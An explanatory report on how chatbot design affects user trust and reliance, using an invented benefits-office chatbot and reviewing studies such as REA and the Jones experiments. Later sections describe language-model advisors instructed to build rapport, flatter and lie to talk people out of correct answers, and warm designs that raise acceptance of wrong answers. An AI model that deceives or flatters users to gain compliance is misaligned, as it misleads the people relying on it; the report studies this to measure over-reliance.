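# Can a chatbot be engineered to win the trust a task needs?

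## What trusting a chatbot with a task involves

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by typing or talking to it in ordinary language. Organisations now give chatbots many jobs that also require a person to accept an answer, hand over information or do something, and whether the person does so depends partly on trust. Most research on the subject takes its idea of trust from two works. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about managers and employees. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, applies the idea to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers.

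People can trust a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See begin with cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A chatbot's designers can likewise win too much trust or too little. A design that makes people readier to believe a program that is often wrong does harm, even if users praise it afterwards.

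Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set these values by training the model on text until it predicts well what comes next. The model then produces a reply by making such predictions repeatedly. Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller set of examples or ratings, that shapes how the model behaves. A system prompt is written instructions that the organisation running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. An organisation can change a chatbot's name or tone in an afternoon by editing the system prompt, without making its answers more accurate.

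The example used throughout is an invented public benefits office that runs a chatbot for people who may be entitled to help with their rent. A claimant describes her household, rent and earnings, and asks whether she qualifies. The chatbot answers, and if the answer is yes, it asks her to upload her last three payslips so that the office can process the claim. The office gets what it wants only if she both accepts the answer and uploads the payslips.

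### Trust and its neighbours

Mayer and colleagues define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability sets this definition apart from looser ones. If the claimant has nothing to lose by believing the assistant, she does not need to trust it. In this report, trust means a person's willingness to depend on a chatbot when they would lose something if it failed them.

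Lee and See define trust a little differently, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this chain, willingness comes one step after trust. The difference matters to people who write questionnaires, but it is more useful for a builder to know that both works place trust in the person's mind, before any action, and tie it to risk.

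Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so an assistant might deserve trust on rent support but not on disability payments. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it in particular, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. Without that condition, a firm that consistently pursued profit at any cost would count as having integrity.

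A program does not obviously want anything, and philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word for relying on one. Lee and See avoid some of this difficulty by replacing each part of trust with a property of automation. Ability becomes performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, which is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is why somebody built it and whether people use it as its designers intended. This last change shifts the question from the software to the people behind it. A benefits office might commission an assistant to help people claim what they are owed or to reduce the number who claim, and a claimant could not easily tell which from the conversation.

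The three factors in the 1995 model are *perceptions* of the other party, and perceptions can be wrong. Here trustworthiness will mean the properties a system really has that would justify depending on it, above all its reliability (how often it is right, or does what it should, on the task) and whether it serves the user's interests. Ordinary users do not seem to distinguish these properties from their perceptions of them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 computer assessments of skin lesions. For each one, they asked how far the person trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Participants had trouble telling the three questions apart, so a user's answer about whether an assistant is trustworthy is mostly evidence about the user's perceptions.

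Reliance is the observable act of accepting a chatbot's answer or advice, and compliance is the observable act of doing what it asks. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. Because the action depends on both quantities, it does not reveal either of them by itself. A claimant whose rent is due on Friday, and who knows of no other way to apply, may upload her payslips to an assistant she deeply distrusts. Mayer and colleagues describe much the same thing among employees, who cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or when they have no alternative. People may also trust a system and not use it. A claimant who trusts the assistant completely may be unable to upload her payslips because she has no scanner, and Lee and See point out that operators sometimes leave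 automation they trust switched off because they lack time or because engaging it is more effort than it is worth.

People also mistake predictability for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody brings him bad news. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly turned down every self-employed claimant would be consistent but not trustworthy.

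A builder should aim for people's trust and reliance to match the system's actual reliability, high where the system does well and low where it does badly. Lee and See call this match calibration. When calibration is poor, people accept wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance).

### Why people respond to programs socially

People do not judge chatbots only on their record, so calibrating their trust takes more than publishing that record. This has been apparent for about as long as chatbots have existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned the sentence back into a question, as a psychotherapist might. It followed rules for rearranging text and did not understand the user's troubles. Some users confided in it anyway,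 which disturbed Weizenbaum.

Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and others later turned such observations into experiments, under the name "computers are social actors". They tested whether findings about how people treat one another held when one party was a computer, and often they did. *Relational Agents*, by Bickmore and Cassell, summarises several of the results. People liked a computer more when it flattered them, and they rated programs that used humour as more likable, cooperative and competent. In an experiment by Youngme Moon, users revealed more intimate information to a computer that gradually "disclosed" things about itself, and they also became more likely to buy a product from it. The competence rating is the most worrying result, because a joke is no evidence of ability, and ability is the part of trustworthiness that a benefits claimant most needs to judge correctly.

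People respond socially to machines, but they do not simply take them for people. Bickmore and Cassell's *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* describes a public kiosk with an animated character, built to give information about restaurants and other local facilities. More than 2,500 people spoke over 10,000 utterances to it, and about a third of the utterances were social. The paper also cites an early experiment in which people who believed they were speaking to a computer used a small vocabulary and clipped, formal phrases, and seldom strayed from the task.

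Users also bring beliefs about machines in general. Communication researchers call this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut from knowing that something is a machine to conclusions about what it will do well or badly. A user may suppose, before seeing any evidence, that a computer is accurate and impartial, or that it will have no feeling for an unusual case. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, discuss the related automation bias, in which people assume that computers are infallible and so trust them too easily. The same assumption makes trust fall sharply when a machine makes a mistake. In research the paper reviews, people lost more trust in a machine that erred on an apparently easy task than they would have in a person. An assistant that adds up a month's wages wrongly may therefore lose more trust than one that misreads an obscure regulation, even if the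 misreading harms the claimant far more.

People can be less forthcoming with a program that seems human than with one that seems like a machine, particularly when it asks for something private. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of medical interviews in which people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer presented as artificial intelligence than to the same kind of character presented as operated by a human. One plausible reason is that nobody seemed to be listening. Similarly, in an older experiment that Bickmore and Cassell cite in *Social Dialogue*, people wrote less and skipped more questions when the program interviewing them had a face than when it used text alone.

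Humanlike language does not reliably raise trust either. Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of an emergency responder consulting a chatbot, which used humanlike language in some versions and machine-like language in others. They also varied what viewers learned about the chatbot's reliability. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale in all six groups, and neither the language nor the reliability information made a significant difference. However, the test was weak because viewers watched someone else's conversation for under two minutes and had nothing of their own at stake, so there was little trust to measure under the 1995 definition.

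### Small talk before the money question

An early attempt to engineer trust for a task came from the MIT Media Lab around 2000. Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell worked there on REA ("Real Estate Agent"), a life-sized animated figure on a projection screen that interviewed people about the home they wanted and then showed them virtual apartments. In *Negotiated Collusion*, a later article on the project, they remark that few intelligent systems had tried to model a user's trust or influence it. They chose estate agency because it normally involves a good deal of social conversation. During the interview, REA also had to ask how much the client could spend.

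That question is awkward between strangers. Bickmore and Cassell treat it as a "face threat", a term from the sociology of conversation for anything that clashes with how a person wants others to see them. They argue that asking about money becomes less threatening once two people know each other better and have found some common ground, which people ordinarily do through small talk.

REA's planning software kept a running score for closeness with the user, and each topic had a minimum score that the conversation had to reach before the program could raise it. When the score was too low, the program favoured small talk. It also weighed whether a remark continued the current topic, whether the user was likely to know about the subject, and how far the remark advanced the interview. In the sample conversation, REA first grumbles about the microphone and its own synthetic voice, then asks where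 the user wants to live and how many bedrooms they need. It then remarks that Boston has grown more expensive before asking what the user can afford. The remark about Boston raises the closeness score and moves the topic towards money. With the weight on closeness turned down, the software asks about money straight after location.

The closeness score rose because small talk had taken place, and it did not measure how the user felt. For many of the small-talk moves, the program registered only that the user had replied and ignored what they said.

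To test whether this worked, Bickmore and Cassell recruited 18 people, mostly students, to play someone looking for an apartment. A hidden human operator ran REA from scripts that matched the planner's output, which avoided speech recognition errors. Some participants talked to a version that kept to business, and others to one that also made small talk. Everyone saw two apartments. The first cost twice the participant's stated limit. The second had the right number of bedrooms and cost 50% more than the limit, at a "negotiable" price. Participants then filled in a standard trust questionnaire and wrote down how much they would be willing to pay for the second apartment.

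Small talk made essentially no difference to how much introverts trusted REA. Extroverts trusted the business-only version less than introverts did, but small talk raised their trust to about the introverts' level. The difference between the two personality types was only just statistically significant (p < .05), and dividing 18 people by personality and version leaves four or five in each group, so it would be rash to base a design on this result.

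The price measure is in some ways more telling. Bickmore and Cassell took the gap between a participant's stated limit and the asking price, and scored how much of it the participant was willing to close, from 0% (not budging) to 100% (paying in full). They had expected more trust to bring higher offers, but they found no significant effect of small talk. The small sample could easily have missed a real effect, and no money was at stake. Still, the experiment shows why a questionnaire score can't replace measuring whether people will do what a task needs.

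The study also could not have shown whether small talk helped people to trust REA *appropriately*, because both versions offered the same apartments on the same terms and so were equally trustworthy. If an agent wins a client's trust and then shows two homes above the client's limit, that is, if anything, a reason to worry about the method.

### Accepting an answer and uploading a payslip

The benefits office might want to copy REA by adding some friendly chat about the cost of living just before the request for payslips. Considering the claimant's two decisions separately helps show what that would and would not achieve. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

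When the assistant tells the claimant whether she qualifies, she has to decide whether to rely on the answer. The assistant's ability matters most here. If it wrongly says no, she may never apply, and she could lose months of support without learning she was entitled to it. If it wrongly says yes, she wastes an application or, worse, receives money she later has to pay back. She would struggle to check the answer, since she asked because she did not know the rules.

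The decision about the payslips is one of compliance, and it carries different risks. A payslip shows who employs her and what she earns, and often includes numbers that would help someone impersonate her. She has to consider who will see the file, how long the office will keep it and whether another department might use it against her. Ability still matters, because a well-meaning but careless office can leak documents. But integrity and benevolence, or purpose in Lee and See's terms, matter most. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee wonders whether to tell a mentor about past mistakes. Even if the mentor is brilliant and scrupulously honest, the employee may keep quiet, because a mentor with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information for the company's benefit.

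Either kind of trustworthiness can exist without the other. An assistant could answer every eligibility question correctly while the office behind it passed payslips to anyone who asked, and an office with impeccable data protection could run an assistant that gets the rules wrong a third of the time. A claimant is using evidence of one kind to judge the other if she uploads her payslips because the eligibility answer sounded expert, or believes the answer because the privacy notice was reassuring.

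She also has little information to judge by. Mayer and colleagues suggest that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more later, as they gain experience of the other party. Their 1995 article proposed this about workplaces but did not test it, and they warn that it may not apply in other settings. If it does, somebody who uses a benefits assistant once will never reach the later stage. She will judge by the office's reputation and what other claimants have told her, and then by the manner of the conversation, which is the easiest of these for a designer to change without improving anything else.

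The rule that people act when trust exceeds perceived risk suggests that reducing the risk is a better option than small talk. The office could delete the payslips once it has decided the claim, and let claimants show them at a counter instead. It could also give anyone the assistant turns away a quick review by a caseworker. Each of these would make it reasonable for claimants to go ahead with less trust, provided the office does what it promises.

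The two decisions also need different checks. Eligibility questions usually have a correct answer, so the office can compare what the assistant told people with what a trained caseworker would have decided. The decision to upload the payslips can't be checked this way, because whether it was right depends on what the office does with the file afterwards, which the transcript doesn't record.

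## Measuring trust against reliability

The benefits office should decide how it will judge its chatbot before anyone writes a greeting or picks a name, because a team that has worked hard on a design can nearly always find some measure that improved. The office should put in a dated document what counts as a right answer, what counts as accepting it, which version the new one must beat, and how much extra harm from wrong answers it would tolerate. Researchers do the same when they preregister a study, as Ventura and colleagues did for their experiment on skin lesions.

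A trained caseworker's decision can serve as the right answer, but acceptance is harder to measure. A claimant who is told she qualifies shows that she accepts the answer by starting an application. If she is told she doesn't qualify, she accepts the answer by doing nothing, which looks the same in the transcript as leaving for an unrelated reason. Testers have to ask people what they now believe, or find out later whether they applied anyway.

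### Asking people

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, in which people mark how far they agree with statements about a system. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) uses the Human-Computer Trust scale, which covers how understandable, competent and reliable a system seems, how attached the person feels to it, and how much faith they have in it. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a shorter questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index, validated on 1,000 people in the United States. Its six items separate cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about competence, from affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond.

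Questionnaires can't always separate the parts of trust that theory separates. The eleven-item Trust in AI Scale builds on Mayer and colleagues' division of trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. When *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried to separate all three in people's answers, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study therefore merged them into "human-like trust" and kept ability as "functionality trust". A claimant deciding about her payslips might believe that the office means well but doubt that it follows its own data rules, and the merged score would hide that doubt from the office.

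Scores also depend on who answers. On the Trust-In-LLMs Index, extroverts and people open to new experience scored higher, and people who had never used a language model scored lower. If the office compared this year's claimants with last year's, it could mistake a difference between the two groups for an effect of changes to the chatbot. Randomly assigning claimants to versions of the chatbot avoids this.

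The more serious problem is that scores on a general questionnaire may barely depend on how well the system works. Ventura and colleagues used another questionnaire called the Trust in AI Scale, this one with 30 items. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the computer did better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, compared with 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust ratings. It is therefore better to ask about a particular answer while the person can still see it. One such question is probably enough, because ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy correlated with one another at between .87 and .93.

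If small talk makes no difference to reliance, the builder needs to know whether it made the chatbot seem any more humanlike, which scales of perceived human-likeness can measure. Part of the older Godspeed questionnaire measures how natural, conscious or lifelike a system seems. The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire measures how inclined a person is to see minds in non-human things generally. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) presents scales for text chatbots, developed from the responses of 373 people. The scales distinguish humanlike appearance, humanlike capacities (to feel, communicate, choose and think) and humanlike personality, which is divided into competence, warmth and morality. Competence also appears in trust questionnaires, so a study that reports a correlation between human-likeness and trust may have measured much the same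 thing twice.

### Watching what people do

Behaviour is better evidence, if the test records enough of it. The simplest measure is how often people's final answers match the chatbot's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, calls this the agreement fraction. This measure also counts agreement the chatbot did not cause. If a claimant already thought she qualified and the chatbot tells her she does, she agrees without having relied on it.

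To get round this, experimenters usually ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the advised answer. It does not record whether the advice was right. Asking for an answer first can also change the result, since Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely less when they must commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. The live service will not ask claimants for a first answer, so a test that does may understate over-reliance. The office could ask only half of its participants for a first answer and compare the two groups.

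Some people switch because they were guessing to begin with. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allow for this with a chance baseline. Their participants answered two-option questions about science, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed some of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, and answered again. When the model argued against someone's first answer, the probability of switching by chance was

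(1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 for no idea to 1 for certain. The reasoning is that with probability c the person knows her answer and keeps it. Otherwise she is tossing a coin, and half the tosses come up on the other side. In the final round Jones and colleagues deliberately used questions on which people were unsure, so the baseline averaged 40%. A switching rate of 45% would have meant very little there, although even an advisor with a record of errors did considerably better than that.

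If 100 claimants are each 60% confident, on this scale, that they don't qualify, the baseline is 20%. If the chatbot says they do qualify and 50 of them switch, that is about 30 more than chance would produce. If the form instead asks for the probability p of being right, a pure guess between two options is 50%, so c = 2p − 1 and the baseline becomes 1 − p. Either way, the formula assumes that people report their confidence accurately. Researchers could check this with a control group that reconsiders its answers without any chatbot. Jones and colleagues also recorded how far confidence moved towards the advised answer, which captures people who became less sure but did not switch.

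For answers that are amounts, there is a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A claimant guesses that she is due £300 a month, the chatbot says £500, and she settles on £450. She has moved £150 of a possible £200, so the weight is 0.75. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33.) A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first guess already matches the advice. An average of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway or from half the people adopting the figure and the rest ignoring it. The weight also doesn't depend on whether £500 was correct.

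### Conversations, checks and requests

All these measures suit a system that delivers one verdict. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that they fit chatbots badly. A chatbot may set out the case for both sides, or a user may adopt its reasoning and reject its recommendation. Its influence can also build up over many turns, which makes it hard to compare a user's judgment before and after the advice. The paper proposes scoring parts of a reply separately, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and checking later whether users achieved what they wanted.

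The office can do some of this cheaply by scoring each part of a reply separately. A typical reply contains a verdict, an amount and a list of documents. A claimant may well accept the verdict but doubt the amount, and separate scores would show that.

Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording how people check answers, for example by opening the sources or asking follow-up questions. If claimants accept nearly everything and check nothing, good results so far may only mean that the chatbot has happened to be right. Checking is ambiguous evidence, though, because people can open a source without reading it, and someone who knows the rules has less need to look them up.

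Compliance is easy to measure as the share of payslip requests that lead to an upload. But this rate doesn't show why people complied, and it treats every upload as a success. Some requests will be mistakes, such as asking for payslips when the office already holds the claimant's earnings. Measuring the rate separately for necessary and unnecessary requests would show whether people can tell them apart.

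Economists measure trust with an investment game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to hand to a second player. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the second player may return some of it or none. Because the first player can lose money, the game is closer than a questionnaire to the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. But *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes hand money over even when the rules forbid any return, so the amount partly reflects generosity. Sharing money with a chatbot is also very different from believing what it says about rent support.

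### When the measures disagree

Buyl and colleagues used a questionnaire, investment games and a persuasion test side by side to measure trust between language models rather than people. One copy of a model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) played the party whose trust was measured, and a second copy played its partner. The experimenters tried 24 ways of building trust. In some, the two copies exchanged a few turns of friendly chat. In others, the first copy's system prompt described a long working relationship, or the experimenters supplied a prewritten conversation.

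The first copy then took the three kinds of test. It answered an 18-question scale designed for human couples, decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to invest, and was given its partner's arguments against its own answers to contentious questions. For each question and model, the argument was the same in every condition, so better arguments could not explain a difference in persuasion.

The results depended heavily on the test. One condition combined friendly chat with a system prompt describing the partner as a trusted confidant. Averaged over the three models, faith in the partner rose by 12 points on the questionnaire and persuasion on contentious questions rose by about 18, while investment in the $100,000 games fell by about 13. Buyl and colleagues report in the published version that, across all 24 conditions, the conditions that raised faith most tended to raise investment in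 the $1,000 games least (a rank correlation of −0.54). Faith was only weakly related to persuasion.

This is not evidence about how people behave, because a model's statement that it trusts its partner is text shaped by training. Buyl and colleagues suspect that sycophancy inflated these statements. Some of the falls may also be artefacts, because a model that began with the most trusting response could change only by becoming less trusting. There are hints of a similar gap in people. In the REA experiment, small talk raised extroverts' questionnaire scores but had no detectable effect on what participants would pay. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that high trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

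### Two versions of the benefits chatbot

To judge calibration, the office has to connect what people accept with what is correct. Three quantities do most of the work:

- over-reliance = P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong answers that people accept
- under-reliance = P(reject | right), the share of right answers that people reject
- discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

Discrimination is 100 percentage points if people accept every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 if they accept right and wrong answers equally often. It equals 100 minus the sum of the other two rates.

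Other authors define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person starts with the right answer and wrong advice changes her mind. This definition isolates the harm caused by the advice, but it leaves out a claimant who wrongly thought she didn't qualify, was wrongly told "no", and never applied. She still lost her rent support, so the office should use the broader definition. Because definitions differ, published rates of over-reliance are often not comparable.

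Suppose the office tests a plain version of its chatbot and a warm one that adds friendly, caring language. Each gives 200 answers, of which 160 (80%) are correct. All the numbers are invented.

| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 128 of 160 (80%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
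| All answers accepted | 144 of 200 (72%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Correct outcomes | 152 of 200 (76%) | 152 of 200 (76%) |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 10 points |

The warm version raises acceptance from 72% to 88%, which would look like a success to a team that measured only acceptance. But claimants accept 16 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones, so the number of correct outcomes, counting a rejected wrong answer as correct, stays at 152. Accepted errors double, and discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, falls from 40 points to 10.

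Comparing average acceptance with average reliability would not reveal this, because both versions are right 80% of the time and the acceptance rates of 72% and 88% are each 8 points from that. Average trust ratings have a similar problem. In the skin-lesion study, they were close to the accuracy participants had experienced, but Ventura and colleagues caution that the match may be due to chance.

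Counting correct outcomes is also flawed, because it rewards blind faith in any system that is usually right. Someone who accepted all 200 answers would reach 160 correct outcomes, more than the users of either version. This would be a fair argument for the warm version if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one did equal harm. If accepting a wrong answer instead does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 32 + 16k for the plain version and 16 + 32k for the warm version, so the warm version is worse whenever k is greater than 1.

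It is probably greater than 1 here, because a claimant who wrongly disbelieves the chatbot may still ask a caseworker, while one who wrongly believes it has no reason to. Scoring the rejection of a wrong answer as correct is generous if the claimant never learns the right one.

### A release rule and a sample size

The example suggests releasing a new version only if neither over-reliance nor under-reliance rises by more than a set margin, say 10 points, compared with the current version. The office needs both limits because limiting only over-reliance would allow a chatbot that nobody believes, and limiting only under-reliance would allow one that everybody believes. Among versions that meet both limits, the office can prefer the one with the highest discrimination.

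To account for sampling error, the rule should apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just to the observed difference. The warm version reduces under-reliance, so it passes on that measure. It clearly fails on over-reliance, which is 40 points higher, with an interval of roughly 20 to 60 points.

Two hundred answers are enough to catch a change that large. They are far too few to clear a harmless version, because only 40 of them are wrong and over-reliance depends on those 40 alone. If a new version really had the same 40% over-reliance as the old one, it would pass this rule only about 15% of the time. A standard approximation for the number of wrong answers needed per version is

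n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates of over-reliance and d is the margin. The constant 7.85 gives a version that is truly no worse an 80% chance of passing. With both rates at 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, n comes to 377. If one answer in five is wrong, the office needs about 1,885 answers for each version.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which holds if 377 people each see five answers, one of them wrong. If each person sees more than one wrong answer, the office should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses to them. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.3, the office needs 490 wrong answers from 245 people.

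Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors, which would also make the test smaller. If half the answers were wrong, the office would need only 754 per version. It could still calculate the totals for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, because the rates are calculated separately for right and wrong answers. But people who keep seeing mistakes may become warier than real claimants. Planted errors belong only in a study of volunteers with made-up cases, never in the live service. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and gave them the correct answers at the end.

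The 10-point margin reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If one answer in five is wrong, the margin allows people to accept two more wrong answers in every hundred answers given. In an office that gives 50,000 answers a year, up to 1,000 more people could act on a mistake, which may well be too many. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the sample needed, to about 1,500 wrong answers per version.

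### Common faults in the studies

Much of the published evidence comes from people unlike the claimants. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues analysed 123 psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 22. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' knowledge. A student solving a physics puzzle also has less at stake than a claimant who could lose her rent. The office should recruit people who have claimed or might claim, including some who find official forms difficult. It should also give them a reason to be careful, as Ventura and colleagues did by offering a bonus for estimating the system's accuracy well, which rewarded attention without rewarding trust.

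Another common fault is testing only a single exchange. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance once and rarely follow it as people gain experience or the system changes. One exchange is a reasonable test for claimants who ask one question and never come back, but a poor one for those who return every month to report their earnings, because they may stop checking the chatbot's answers after several good ones.

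Self-reports alone don't establish whether people would act on what a chatbot tells them. Ventura and colleagues collected ratings of trust and accuracy with some care, but their participants never had to act on a prediction, so we can't tell from the ratings who would have skipped a visit to the doctor. Researchers also can't calculate over-reliance from a trial in which the chatbot makes no mistakes, because participants have no wrong answers to accept.

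Some tests also give participants more help than the real service would. If the office tells participants the correct answer after each decision, they are getting ground-truth feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to tell good advisors from bad ones only when they had this feedback. A claimant who accepts a wrong "no" may never find out it was wrong, so at least one group in the test should get no feedback until the end.

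## How well users judge a chatbot's reliability

Before designing a chatbot, the benefits office needs to know how much people already believe chatbots. The office will have to win claimants over if they start out doubtful, but if they start out ready to believe, its main worry is what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The fullest evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, which followed people through a series of conversations with the same advisor.

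### Five conversations with an advisor

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down.) The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. The participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

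In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed it to build rapport while arguing for its assigned answer, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In every group it agreed with the participant's own answer twice and disagreed twice, so nobody could judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

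Experiments 1 and 2 differed only in that participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Both ended on a question the participant was very unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (average confidence 95%). The advisor had to talk the student out of that answer.

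The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the final conversation.

| Advisor's record | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied more on advisors with better records. But 61% of unsure participants still followed an advisor they had just seen get all four answers wrong, well above the roughly 40% expected by chance. Without feedback, an advisor's record made no detectable difference. People who were sure of their answer relied slightly more on the advisor that had always been wrong, though that gap could easily be chance.

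The advisor's final answer in Experiment 3 was always wrong, so the figures show how often participants over-relied on it. The rate was highest, at 67%, for the advisor with a perfect record that participants had been able to confirm. They had correctly learned that it was usually right, and most of them gave up a correct answer the first time it was wrong. People will be more likely to accept each mistake from a chatbot that earns trust honestly, even though it will make fewer of them.

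People without feedback could partly tell an advisor's true answers from its false ones. In the opening conversations of Experiment 3, where they were fairly sure of their own answers, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted theirs and 48% of the false ones. But resisting an advisor's false answers did not make them warier of it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

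Earlier research on advice between people was more encouraging. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisors were good without ever seeing the correct dates. A guess that is centuries out shows that the advisor doesn't know. Similarly, a claimant would probably notice the mistake if the chatbot said she was due £5,000 a month, but a plain "no, you don't qualify" gives her no such clue.

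### What conversation adds

Half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations and instead saw a single message from "the LLM Assistant" stating the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. Having a conversation more than doubled over-reliance on the final question, where 42% of those who had one adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

Feedback affected reliance on bare hints in much the same way, with 25% following a source that had always been right and 6% following one that had always been wrong. People can therefore learn from a source's record without any rapport. Conversation seems mainly to have made the advisor more persuasive, regardless of its record.

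Having the advisor argue for its answers did have one benefit. In the opening rounds without feedback, people who saw only hints accepted false answers about as often as true ones (32% and 25%), so people resisted false answers more than true ones only when the advisor had to argue for them. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that this difference depended on how sure people were beforehand. At 50% confidence, true answers were only about 1 point more persuasive than false ones. At 90% the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confidently right resisted false arguments. Confidence is an unreliable defence, though, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and a claimant who asks about her entitlement is usually unsure.

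The researchers also classified what the advisor did in each conversation. The odds of success were about 2.5 times higher when the advisor's first message included flattery, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this result does not show that flattery caused the success.

### Language models and human advisors

The participants in Experiment 4 were adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor was right either every time or half the time.

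Over all five conversations, people ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%, so people were already more likely to adopt the language model's answer before either kind of advisor had a track record.

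In the final conversation, people followed the advice of a model with a perfect record 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a model with a mixed record. The difference was much smaller for human advisors, at 51% and 45%, and may be due to chance.

These results don't show that claimants trust a chatbot more than a caseworker, because a trained caseworker would surely have been more convincing than these human advisors. The advisors were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they themselves had given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

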